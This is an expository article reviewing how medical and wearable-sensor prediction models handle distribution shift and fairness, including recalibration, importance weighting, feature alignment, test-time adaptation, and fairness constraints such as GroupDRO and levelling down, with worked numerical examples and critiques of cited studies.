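Suppose one person in ten had the disease in the training data, but only one in a hundred has it in the target group. A predicted risk of 50 percent means odds of 1. Correcting for the difference in prevalence gives odds of 1 × (1/99) / (1/9) = 0.09, or a risk of about 8 percent. When more than prevalence has changed, developers can use labelled cases from the target group to fit a straight line from the logarithm of the predicted odds to that of the true odds. This takes much less data than fine-tuning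 because it estimates only two numbers, the line's slope and intercept. Developers can also keep the predicted risks and choose a new threshold that gives an acceptable rate of missed cases in the target group.

These corrections normally don't change how a model ranks patients, so they cannot improve AUC. A correction can also fail in a new setting. One narrowed an age gap in general intensive care but widened it in cardiac units.

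### Group attributes and separate models

Another option is to give the model a person's group as an input, which can make it better on average but worse for some groups. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an invented example of 101 people in which young men and older women have a condition, while young women and older men do not. A simple model without age or sex predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors. With both attributes, the best model makes 24 errors, but all of them are in young women, for whom the first model made none.

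This happens because the model adds one fixed amount to the risk for being young and another for being female. It has no way to represent that the combination has a different effect. The same problem appeared when the researchers predicted sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. These are error rates on the training data, and the researchers report similar effects on test data:

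| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

In four or more of six clinical data sets, Suriyakumar and colleagues found a statistically significant harm of this kind to at least one group. They tested several groups in each data set at a lenient 10 percent significance level, so some of these harms may be due to chance.

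Training a separate model for each group lets each input affect the prediction differently in each group. For sleep apnoea, this cut the overall test error from 33 to 26 percent, but one group's error still rose by about 8 points. In another data set, separate models increased the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10 percent. Splitting the data leaves the least training data for the smallest groups, and the original model often performed badly on these groups.

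Separate models can still be much better when groups differ. A model that predicted deaths among patients with acute kidney injury had an error of 55.5 percent for Black women, even with race and sex as inputs. A model trained only on Black women reduced that error by roughly 30 percentage points.

To avoid harm, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest training one model without group attributes and comparing it with the personalised model in every group. They also check whether any group would get better predictions by reporting a different identity. In the kidney data, error for men recorded as neither Black nor White would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported another race. Developers can then use whichever model works best for each group, but they should confirm the choice on new patients, because the best of three models in a small sample may have scored highest by chance.

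### Reweighting the source data

Sometimes developers have recordings from the target group but no labels. Importance weighting uses these to make the source data count as if they came from the target group. It multiplies the loss on each source example by

w(x) = p target(x) / p source(x)

where p(x) is how common the input x is in each group. The source frequency cancels, since p source(x) × w(x) = p target(x). As *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains, the weighted loss on source data is then an unbiased estimate of the loss in the target group.

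Suppose 1,000 source recordings consist of 900 from fast walkers and 100 from slow walkers, while the target group is half and half. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for fast walkers and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for slow ones. Results now depend heavily on the 100 slow recordings, so they are noisier:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

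The 1,000 recordings are now about as informative as 360 drawn directly from the target group. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a compromise in which each weight is raised to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots would increase the effective sample to 800, but slow walkers would get only 25 percent of the total weight instead of half.

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) notes that the source data must also cover the range of the target group's data. If nobody in the source group walks with a shuffle, the source data contain no shuffling steps to weight more heavily.

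Giving extra weight to training data that don't fit the task can further reduce a model's performance. In *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion* (2026), a model that graded the severity of walking problems in Parkinson's disease gave healthy people in web videos an average grade of about 1.4, compared with 0.44 for patients graded 0 by human raters. Adding 271 of the healthy clips to the training data with a grade of 0 lowered macro-F1 from 0.363 to 0.311, and counting each of those clips three times lowered it to 0.282.

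The weights can also lose their effect in large networks. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting images of one animal up to 128 times as heavily as images of the other. The weights strongly affected the answers early in training, but after about 230 passes through the data, all the networks labelled about half of the test images as dogs, whatever the weights. A large network can eventually fit every training example, which leaves no errors for the weights to trade off. Penalising large parameter values restored some of the effect.

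Vo also reports a negligible benefit under covariate shift. That result is uninformative, because even a network trained without any shift was right only about half the time on a task with two possible answers.

### Making the two groups' features look alike

Feature alignment changes the features so that the two groups have similar distributions. A simple version matches the average and the spread of each feature:

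new value = (value − target average) / target spread × source spread + source average

Features from a new group can be rescaled to match the average and spread of the source group. If peak acceleration averages 1 with a spread of 0.2 in people who shuffle, and 3 with a spread of 0.6 in the source group, a value of 1.2 becomes 3.6, because each is one spread above its group's average. Other versions also match covariances, which describe how features vary together.

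Adversarial training can reduce more complicated differences between groups. It adds a second network, called a discriminator, that is trained to predict from the features which group a recording came from. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a game between the two networks. The original network learns to label the source data correctly while producing features from which the discriminator cannot identify the group.

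Alignment can match the wrong activities when their prevalence differs. Suppose the source data contain 50 windows of walking and 50 of standing, while the target data contain 20 of walking and 80 of standing. If alignment makes the two feature distributions identical and the model labels every source window correctly, it will label 50 of the target windows as walking. Only 20 are, so at least 30 labels must be wrong. This is true even if the two groups walk and stand in exactly the same way, in which case the model would have made no errors without alignment.

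Differences this large occur in real data. In the stroke study by O'Brien and colleagues, sitting, lying and standing made up 83 percent of the healthy data and 54 percent of the stroke data, so by the same arithmetic, perfect alignment would mislabel at least 29 percent of the stroke survivors' windows.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general form of this limit and show that alignment can fail even when prevalence is equal in both groups. In their example, source values lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half are positive. Target values lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half are positive. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both groups correctly. Adding 1 to the source values and subtracting 1 from the target values aligns the groups perfectly between 0 and 1. But the positives are now in the upper half for the source group and the lower half for the target group, so a model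 that labels every source example correctly gets every target example wrong.

*Multi-scale Frequency-Aware Adversarial Network for Parkinson's Disease Assessment Using Wearable Sensors* (2025) describes a partial remedy. Its discriminator receives the features combined with the model's predicted severity, so it can compare patients with similar severity. This works only if the model's predictions for new patients are already mostly right.

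### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift

Unlabelled recordings from a new group are not always enough to adapt a model to it. Suppose two groups each supply 100 windows of the same rhythmic wrist movement. In the first group, 90 windows are walking and 10 are tremor; in the second, 10 are walking and 90 are tremor. The unlabelled recordings are identical, so any method must give the same answers for both groups. A method that labels every window as walking would be right 90 times in the first group and 10 times in the second, and more unlabelled recordings would not help.

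*Where Does EEG Help Wearable Freezing of Gait Detection?* (2026) describes a detector for freezing, a sudden inability to step that affects some people with Parkinson's disease. The researchers trained it on patients whose recordings included freezes with nearly still legs but no labelled voluntary stops. In another group of patients, it classified 99.7 percent of voluntary stops as freezing. Still legs had meant freezing in the training data, but in the second group they often meant a voluntary stop. Adding brain recordings helped distinguish freezes from voluntary stops, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 within the second group.

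### Adapting while the model is in use

Test-time adaptation updates a model using the unlabelled data that arrive as someone uses it. Some methods recalculate the averages and spreads that a network uses to normalise its features. These methods need a typical mix of activities. If someone sits all morning, rescaling can stretch small differences between windows of sitting data until some of them look like movement. Other methods treat the network's confident predictions as correct labels, or adjust the network to make its predictions more confident. These methods can reinforce the network's mistakes.

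Zhou, Xie and Jie (2026), in *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, tested eight existing methods of adapting models from one person to another, using recordings from daily life. On one data set, macro-F1 was 66.9 percent without adaptation. Four of the methods lowered it, one of them to 23.7 percent. On another data set, seven of the eight lowered macro-F1, three of them by less than half a point.

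Zhou and colleagues' own method raised macro-F1 from 66.9 to 76.7 percent on the first data set and from 41.4 to 48.8 percent on the other. It relies on people rarely changing activity from one window to the next. If the new features resemble those expected from the previous activity, the method favours the same label. If they differ sharply, the label can change to the activity that best matches the direction of the difference. The study did not test people with impairments. If a model consistently labels slow, shuffling steps as standing, favouring the previous label would tend to preserve the error.

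Corrections for a moved sensor have worked better. *REFIT*, described earlier as a way to detect such moves, also tries to undo them. It tests the 24 ways a box-shaped sensor can sit in its strap and keeps the one whose average acceleration, which is mostly gravity, and covariances best match the training data. For a watch on the other wrist, it also tests mirror images.

Tang tested this method on 15 people who had reattached some of their own sensors. For models that had not been trained on the person, the method raised accuracy from 55 to 96 percent, while the best competing method reached 83 percent. When the sensor was on the other side of the body, accuracy rose from 44 to 71 percent on average, compared with 50 percent for the best competing method.

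A turned watch records the same movement on different axes, so a rotation can undo the change. Rotation can't correct for an impairment such as a stroke, because the movement itself is different. The closest comparison in Tang's experiments is a sensor worn on a different part of the body, which also records different movement. In those tests, the method brought accuracy close to its original level in only 1.4 percent of cases.

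Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast between new positions and new users. Their system, *SenseAgent*, computes statistics from unlabelled recordings, and a language model uses these to choose a correction, which a separate check can reject. One correction re-expresses the signal relative to the direction of gravity. The table gives macro-F1 before and after adaptation, and how often the gravity correction would have done harm if always applied.

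| Data set | New users | New positions or devices | Runs harmed by always using gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.15 → 0.30 | 7% |
| TNDA | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.45 → 0.53 | 29% |
| HHAR | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 62% |
| Feng | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 98% |

The gravity correction helped most where the original network did worst. The Feng training data already covered eight body positions, so the network needed the correction less. Choosing a correction for each case avoided most of the harm, but *SenseAgent* still did worse than the unadapted network in about a quarter of the TNDA runs. For new users, it made almost no difference on average. These were ordinary participants in public data sets. People with impairments may move less like the training group, so adaptation could help or harm them more.

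### What calibration asks of the user

Methods that adapt a model without labelled data are unreliable for new people, so users often have to help calibrate the model themselves. The review *From Functional Nanomaterials to Trustworthy Wearable Sensing Systems* treats this calibration as a burden of deployment. It recommends that researchers report how many minutes and labelled samples each user supplies, what reference equipment the labels require, and whether the user took the device off before the test. Some of that equipment is impractical at home, such as the force-measuring treadmill that one exoskeleton needed.

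People with severe impairments may have to make the most movement attempts to adapt a model. In the stroke study by Wang and colleagues, one attempt to open the hand and one to close it gave the two less impaired participants much of the available benefit. The most impaired participant's model improved more slowly and kept benefiting from further attempts. Even with all the data, it followed no more than 45 percent of her changes of intention correctly. The labels are also less reliable for such users, because they come from the timing of on-screen cues, and people often start a movement late after a stroke.

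Calibration may not last, either, because fatigue and muscle stiffness can change the signal within one session, and a new brace, recovery or worsening disease can change it over months. Recalibrating for five minutes a day would take about 30 hours a year.

Calibration also complicates approval, because every user has a slightly different model. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out how a model may change after authorisation and how the manufacturer will test the changes. The plan can allow changes specific to individual patients, but testing a model on one patient takes more labelled data from that patient. Measuring a success rate of 80 percent to within 10 points takes about 60 attempts, whereas the stroke survivors made 24 attempts to train their models.

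## Do fairness constraints close the gap without harming anyone?

Fairness constraints can close a gap at the hospital that supplied the training data, but they often make the model worse for some patients, and the gap may return when another hospital uses the model. In the main comparisons on medical images, no constraint reliably did better than ordinary training or giving every group equal weight. A training framework that made the news in August 2026 reduced missed diagnoses in every group its developers tested, but reweighting narrowed the gap almost as much.

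### Four targets

A fairness constraint is a requirement that a model's results be similar, or at least good enough, across groups. Developers commonly aim for one of four targets:

- Equal sensitivity: the model detects the same share of ill people in each group.
- Equal sensitivity and specificity, also called equalised odds: it also clears the same share of healthy people in each group.
- Equal probability calibration: predicted risks match how often the disease occurs in every group.
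- The best result for the worst-off group, also called minimax fairness: the group with the highest error should have as low an error as possible.

Only the last target allows a gap. It selects the model h that achieves

min over h of (max over groups g of the error of h in g)

### Why some targets conflict

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, take a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity in both groups. The disease is four times as common in group A as in group B.

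| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 400 | 100 |
| Ill people flagged | 320 | 80 |
| Healthy people flagged | 60 | 90 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 84% | 47% |

The test meets the second target, but no single risk figure for a flagged person is right in both groups. Developers could restore calibration by reporting a risk of 84 percent for flagged people in group A and 47 percent for those in group B. But a doctor who treats anyone with a risk above 50 percent would then treat everyone flagged in group A and nobody in group B.

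*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) cites a general result about risk scores. If prevalence differs between groups and the model is imperfect, its scores cannot meet three conditions at once: calibration in every group, the same average score for ill people across groups, and the same average score for healthy people across groups. Minimax fairness has no such built-in conflict, although someone still has to decide which error to minimise.

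### How training enforces a target

The simplest method is the reweighting described earlier, with weights that make each group count equally in training.

A second method adds a penalty for the gap:

training loss = average loss + λ × gap

Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.10, and another has a loss of 0.34 and a gap of 0.02. With λ at 0.2, the totals (loss plus λ times the gap) are 0.32 and 0.344, so training favours the first model. With λ at 1, they are 0.40 and 0.36, so it favours the second. The penalty shrinks by the same amount whether the worse-served group improves or the better-served group gets worse.

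Adversarial training, described earlier as a way to make two groups' features look alike, can also remove information about sex, age or race. In one version, a second network is trained to predict a patient's group from the disease score, separately for ill and healthy patients. If its predictions are no better than chance, ill patients' scores have the same distribution in every group, and so do healthy patients' scores. Any shared threshold then gives every group the same sensitivity and the same specificity.

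Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, aims for the fourth target. It gives each group a weight, and after each training step it updates the weights:

new weight of g = old weight of g × e^(step size × loss of g), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

Suppose groups A and B both start with a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 0.6, and the step size is 1. Multiplying each weight by the exponential of its group's loss gives 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61 and 0.5 × 1.82 = 0.91, which rescale to 0.40 and 0.60. The network's next step reduces 0.40 × (loss of A) + 0.60 × (loss of B). If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, group B's weight would reach 98 percent.

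Giving group B more weight in training works well if it lowers that group's loss. If the task is simply harder in group B, the weight keeps growing, which shifts training away from group A without helping group B.

### Tests on chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on two chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or "no finding", and measured results by age, sex and ethnicity. Some of the alternatives were designed to equalize error rates across groups, and others, including GroupDRO, to improve performance for the group with the worst results.

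No method significantly outperformed balancing group sizes. Balancing sometimes did better than ordinary training or training a separate model for each group, especially in AUC.

The researchers then increased the penalty in three of the methods that aim for equal error rates. With a large enough penalty, sensitivity and specificity became equal across ethnic groups, but AUC fell and calibration worsened. The only gain for any group was in sensitivity, which sometimes rose as specificity fell.

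These methods may have had little to repair. The ordinary model had similar AUC and calibration error for Black and White patients. With a shared threshold, it missed more illness in Black patients but raised fewer false alarms for them. Critics of the 2021 underdiagnosis study attributed the same pattern to the threshold. Retraining the whole network is an indirect way to correct a threshold problem.

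The labels were also poor. A radiologist read 1,200 reports that software had labelled "no finding" and agreed with only 64 percent of the labels. Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. A constraint that equalises error rates measured against these labels could therefore leave the true error rates unequal for young and old patients.

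### Tests across many data sets

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) ran a broader comparison in *MEDFAIR*, training more than 7,000 models on ten collections of X-rays, skin photographs, eye images, and heart, lung and brain scans. For each pairing of a collection with a patient characteristic, they ranked ordinary training and ten alternatives by overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-served group and the gap between groups.

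None of the ten methods was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three measures, either on images from the original collection or on images from elsewhere. SWAD, which averages the network's settings over many training steps, ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC. It does not consider patients' groups, and it sometimes widened the gap between them while improving results for everyone.

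These comparisons could easily have missed a modest benefit, though they probably would have detected a large and consistent one. With 11 methods and about 20 combinations, a method had to rank more than three places above ordinary training on average to count as significantly better. Some collections were also small, with as few as 110 scans.

Choosing between finished models made a clearer difference. Developers usually train many versions of a network and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues first discarded any version if another did better for one group and no worse for the others. From the rest, they kept the one with the highest AUC in the worst-served group. This significantly improved that group's AUC without significantly reducing overall AUC. The method requires no change to training, but it does require enough patients from each group to compare the versions.

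### When a fair model moves to another hospital

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's fairness carries over to data from other sources. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. They then tested them on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

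On MIMIC-CXR itself, the constraints looked successful. Ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. GroupDRO and adversarial training produced networks with almost no gap and a similar overall AUC.

The newer networks had drawbacks that AUC did not show, so this result may not contradict the 2022 experiment, in which equalizing error rates lowered AUC. For "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.85. Their precision and F1 were also worse. A network could produce this pattern by raising every score in one group, which leaves the AUC within that group unchanged but makes the group's predicted risks wrong.

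At other hospitals, the gaps often returned. A network with a high AUC on MIMIC-CXR usually had a relatively high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, networks with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between the two gaps was positive but weak.

A model can become unfair when moving it to a new dataset affects one group more than another. On CheXpert, the dataset it was trained on, one network labelled ill women and ill men "no finding" at almost exactly the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, this rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Nobody could have measured this difference in advance using only CheXpert's data, so no constraint based on that data alone could have accounted for it.

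Networks whose features encoded the least information about a patient's age, sex or race held up best. Across 42 tests at new sites, choosing a network on this basis gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. Adversarial removal of group information did best of the six training methods.

That finding is worth following up, but its statistical support is weaker than it looks. The paper reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which probably come from comparing resampled copies of the same results, as in the CheXzero study. The researchers also considered only networks whose AUC on MIMIC-CXR was close to that of the best ordinary network, so the result does not support removing group information when doing so lowers AUC substantially.

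### The levelling-down objection

An easy way to equalize a model's results across groups is to make it worse for the group it serves better. Suppose that each of two groups has 1,000 ill people, and that a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 in group A and 0.80 in group B. Lowering group A's sensitivity to 0.80 closes the gap, but the model then misses 100 more ill people in group A and finds no more in group B. In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticized much of fair machine learning for this kind of levelling down.

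| Model | Missed in A | Missed in B | Total missed | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 200 | 300 | 10 points |
| Equal, by lowering A | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0 points |
| Worse for both | 220 | 230 | 450 | 1 point |
| Compromise | 130 | 150 | 280 | 2 points |
| No harm | 100 | 150 | 250 | 5 points |

Judged by the gap alone, the model that misses fewest people comes fourth out of five, and the model that misses most comes second.

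Levelling down also happens in practice, as it did in the 2022 chest X-ray tests with large penalties. Zong and colleagues cite work by Zietlow and colleagues in which image models often became more equal by getting worse for both groups. Panchumarthi and colleagues applied GroupDRO to a heart-rate network trained on hospital recordings and tested on smartphone recordings. The gap in error between the sexes fell from 4.9 to 2.0 beats per minute, but average error rose from 21 to 38 for women and from 16 to 36 for men.

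### Can a different target avoid the harm?

Minimax fairness gives developers no reason to level down, but it doesn't rule out leveling down. In the table, the worst-served group has a sensitivity of 0.80 under both the ordinary model and the one that lowers group A, so the two models tie on this criterion. Minimax fairness would also allow a large loss in group A for a tiny gain in group B.

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) apply a no-harm rule, which requires that no group have a higher error than it would under ordinary training. Among models that lower the error for both groups, they choose the one with the smallest gap between them.

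Tan and colleagues compared about a dozen methods on seven image collections. Many of the methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat ordinary training that had been carefully tuned. Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, gave the most consistent improvement, often raising accuracy while narrowing the gap. Only two of the seven collections were medical, both of skin conditions, and most of the others were photographs of people. Augmentation is a sensible first thing to try on medical images, but these results are limited evidence that it will work on X-rays or sensor data.

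### Separate thresholds

Developers can also keep the model unchanged and use a lower threshold for the group with more missed cases. This finds more ill people in group B without affecting group A, but it also causes more false alarms in group B. Suppose a lower threshold raises group B's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers its specificity from 0.90 to 0.80. If 10 percent of the group is ill, there are 9,000 healthy people for every 1,000 ill people, so finding 100 more cases causes 900 more false alarms. If 40 percent is ill, finding 100 more cases causes 150 more false alarms.

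Whether separate thresholds harm group B depends on what happens to people after the model flags them. Nine false alarms for each extra case detected may be acceptable if the next step is a quick scan, but much less so if it is surgery.

Separate thresholds also require the hospital to know each patient's group, and they can conflict with medical guidelines. If a guideline recommends a drug for anyone with a risk above 10 percent, equalising error rates might mean giving it to patients above 6 percent in one group and above 14 percent in another. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues warn that constraints built into training can have the same effect less visibly, by distorting the predicted risks while the official threshold stays the same.

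### When a loss may be a fair price

Some loss for the better-served group is easier to justify when patients compete for a scarce resource. Suppose 100 people in each group need a place in a care programme with 170 places. If a model gives 90 places to group A and 80 to group B, moving five from A to B gives each group 85 without reducing the number of people helped.

Diagnosing cancer in one person does not usually prevent a doctor from diagnosing it in another. Zong and colleagues therefore suggest giving priority to equality when allocating limited resources, such as intensive-care beds, and to the worst-served group's results in diagnosis. But if a clinic can scan only 50 people a week, a model used to choose who gets a scan is also allocating a limited resource.

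### A 2026 claim of fairness without loss

Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) presented a training framework called CMAC-MMD in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) reported in August that the framework narrows gaps in missed diagnoses without reducing overall accuracy.

CMAC-MMD trains a network to match each image with a sentence that describes the right diagnosis. It measures the network's certainty as the image's similarity to the right sentence minus its similarity to the closest wrong one, and penalises differences between groups in the whole distribution of certainty. It needs each patient's age, sex or race only during training.

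The researchers first tested it on a collection of 10,015 skin images, with six groups defined by age and sex. The gap is the difference in sensitivity between the best- and worst-served groups:

| Training method | AUC | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| GroupDRO | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Repeating examples from small groups | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting | 0.97 | 0.28 |
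| CMAC-MMD | 0.97 | 0.26 |

Reweighting matched CMAC-MMD's AUC and achieved more than 90 percent of its reduction in the gap. CMAC-MMD had a clearer lead on a measure that combines differences in sensitivity and specificity, scoring 0.058 against 0.081, where lower is better. Still, the results mostly agree with the 2022 X-ray study, which found that more complicated methods did not significantly outperform simple balancing. The ordinary network may also have been an easy baseline, because the researchers used the same learning rate for every method, a kind of comparison that Tan and colleagues criticise.

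The gap is uncertain because the test images included only 13 cancers in women aged 40 or under and eight in men of that age. One more missed cancer among the young men would lower their sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. The paper's own counts of missed cancers imply that the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.20, a smaller improvement than its headline result. The counts do support the claim that no group did worse on missed diagnoses, since missed cancers fell in all six groups, from 64 to 46 in total.

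The glaucoma results are weaker. The headline gap fell from 0.41 to 0.31, and AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.72, which could be chance. But the counts by group imply that the gap widened slightly, from 0.30 to 0.32. CMAC-MMD missed fewer cases than ordinary training in all eight groups, yet it still missed most cases in every group and 521 of 721 overall, which is a more serious problem than the gap.

Zhang, Dunn and colleagues also tested the skin model on about 12,000 images from another collection. CMAC-MMD still narrowed the gap, which was 0.15 compared with 0.23 under ordinary training. AUC fell to 0.76 and 0.77 respectively. This is encouraging, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that fairness carried over reasonably well in about half of their combinations, so one success on one outside collection is weak evidence that the method will work at other hospitals.

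The method may also conflict with calibration. About 6 percent of the lesions in women aged 40 or under were malignant, compared with 38 percent in men over 60, so a well-calibrated model should often predict with more certainty that a young woman's lesion is harmless than that an older man's is. Training the model to be equally certain across groups could make its predicted risks less accurate, and the researchers did not measure calibration.
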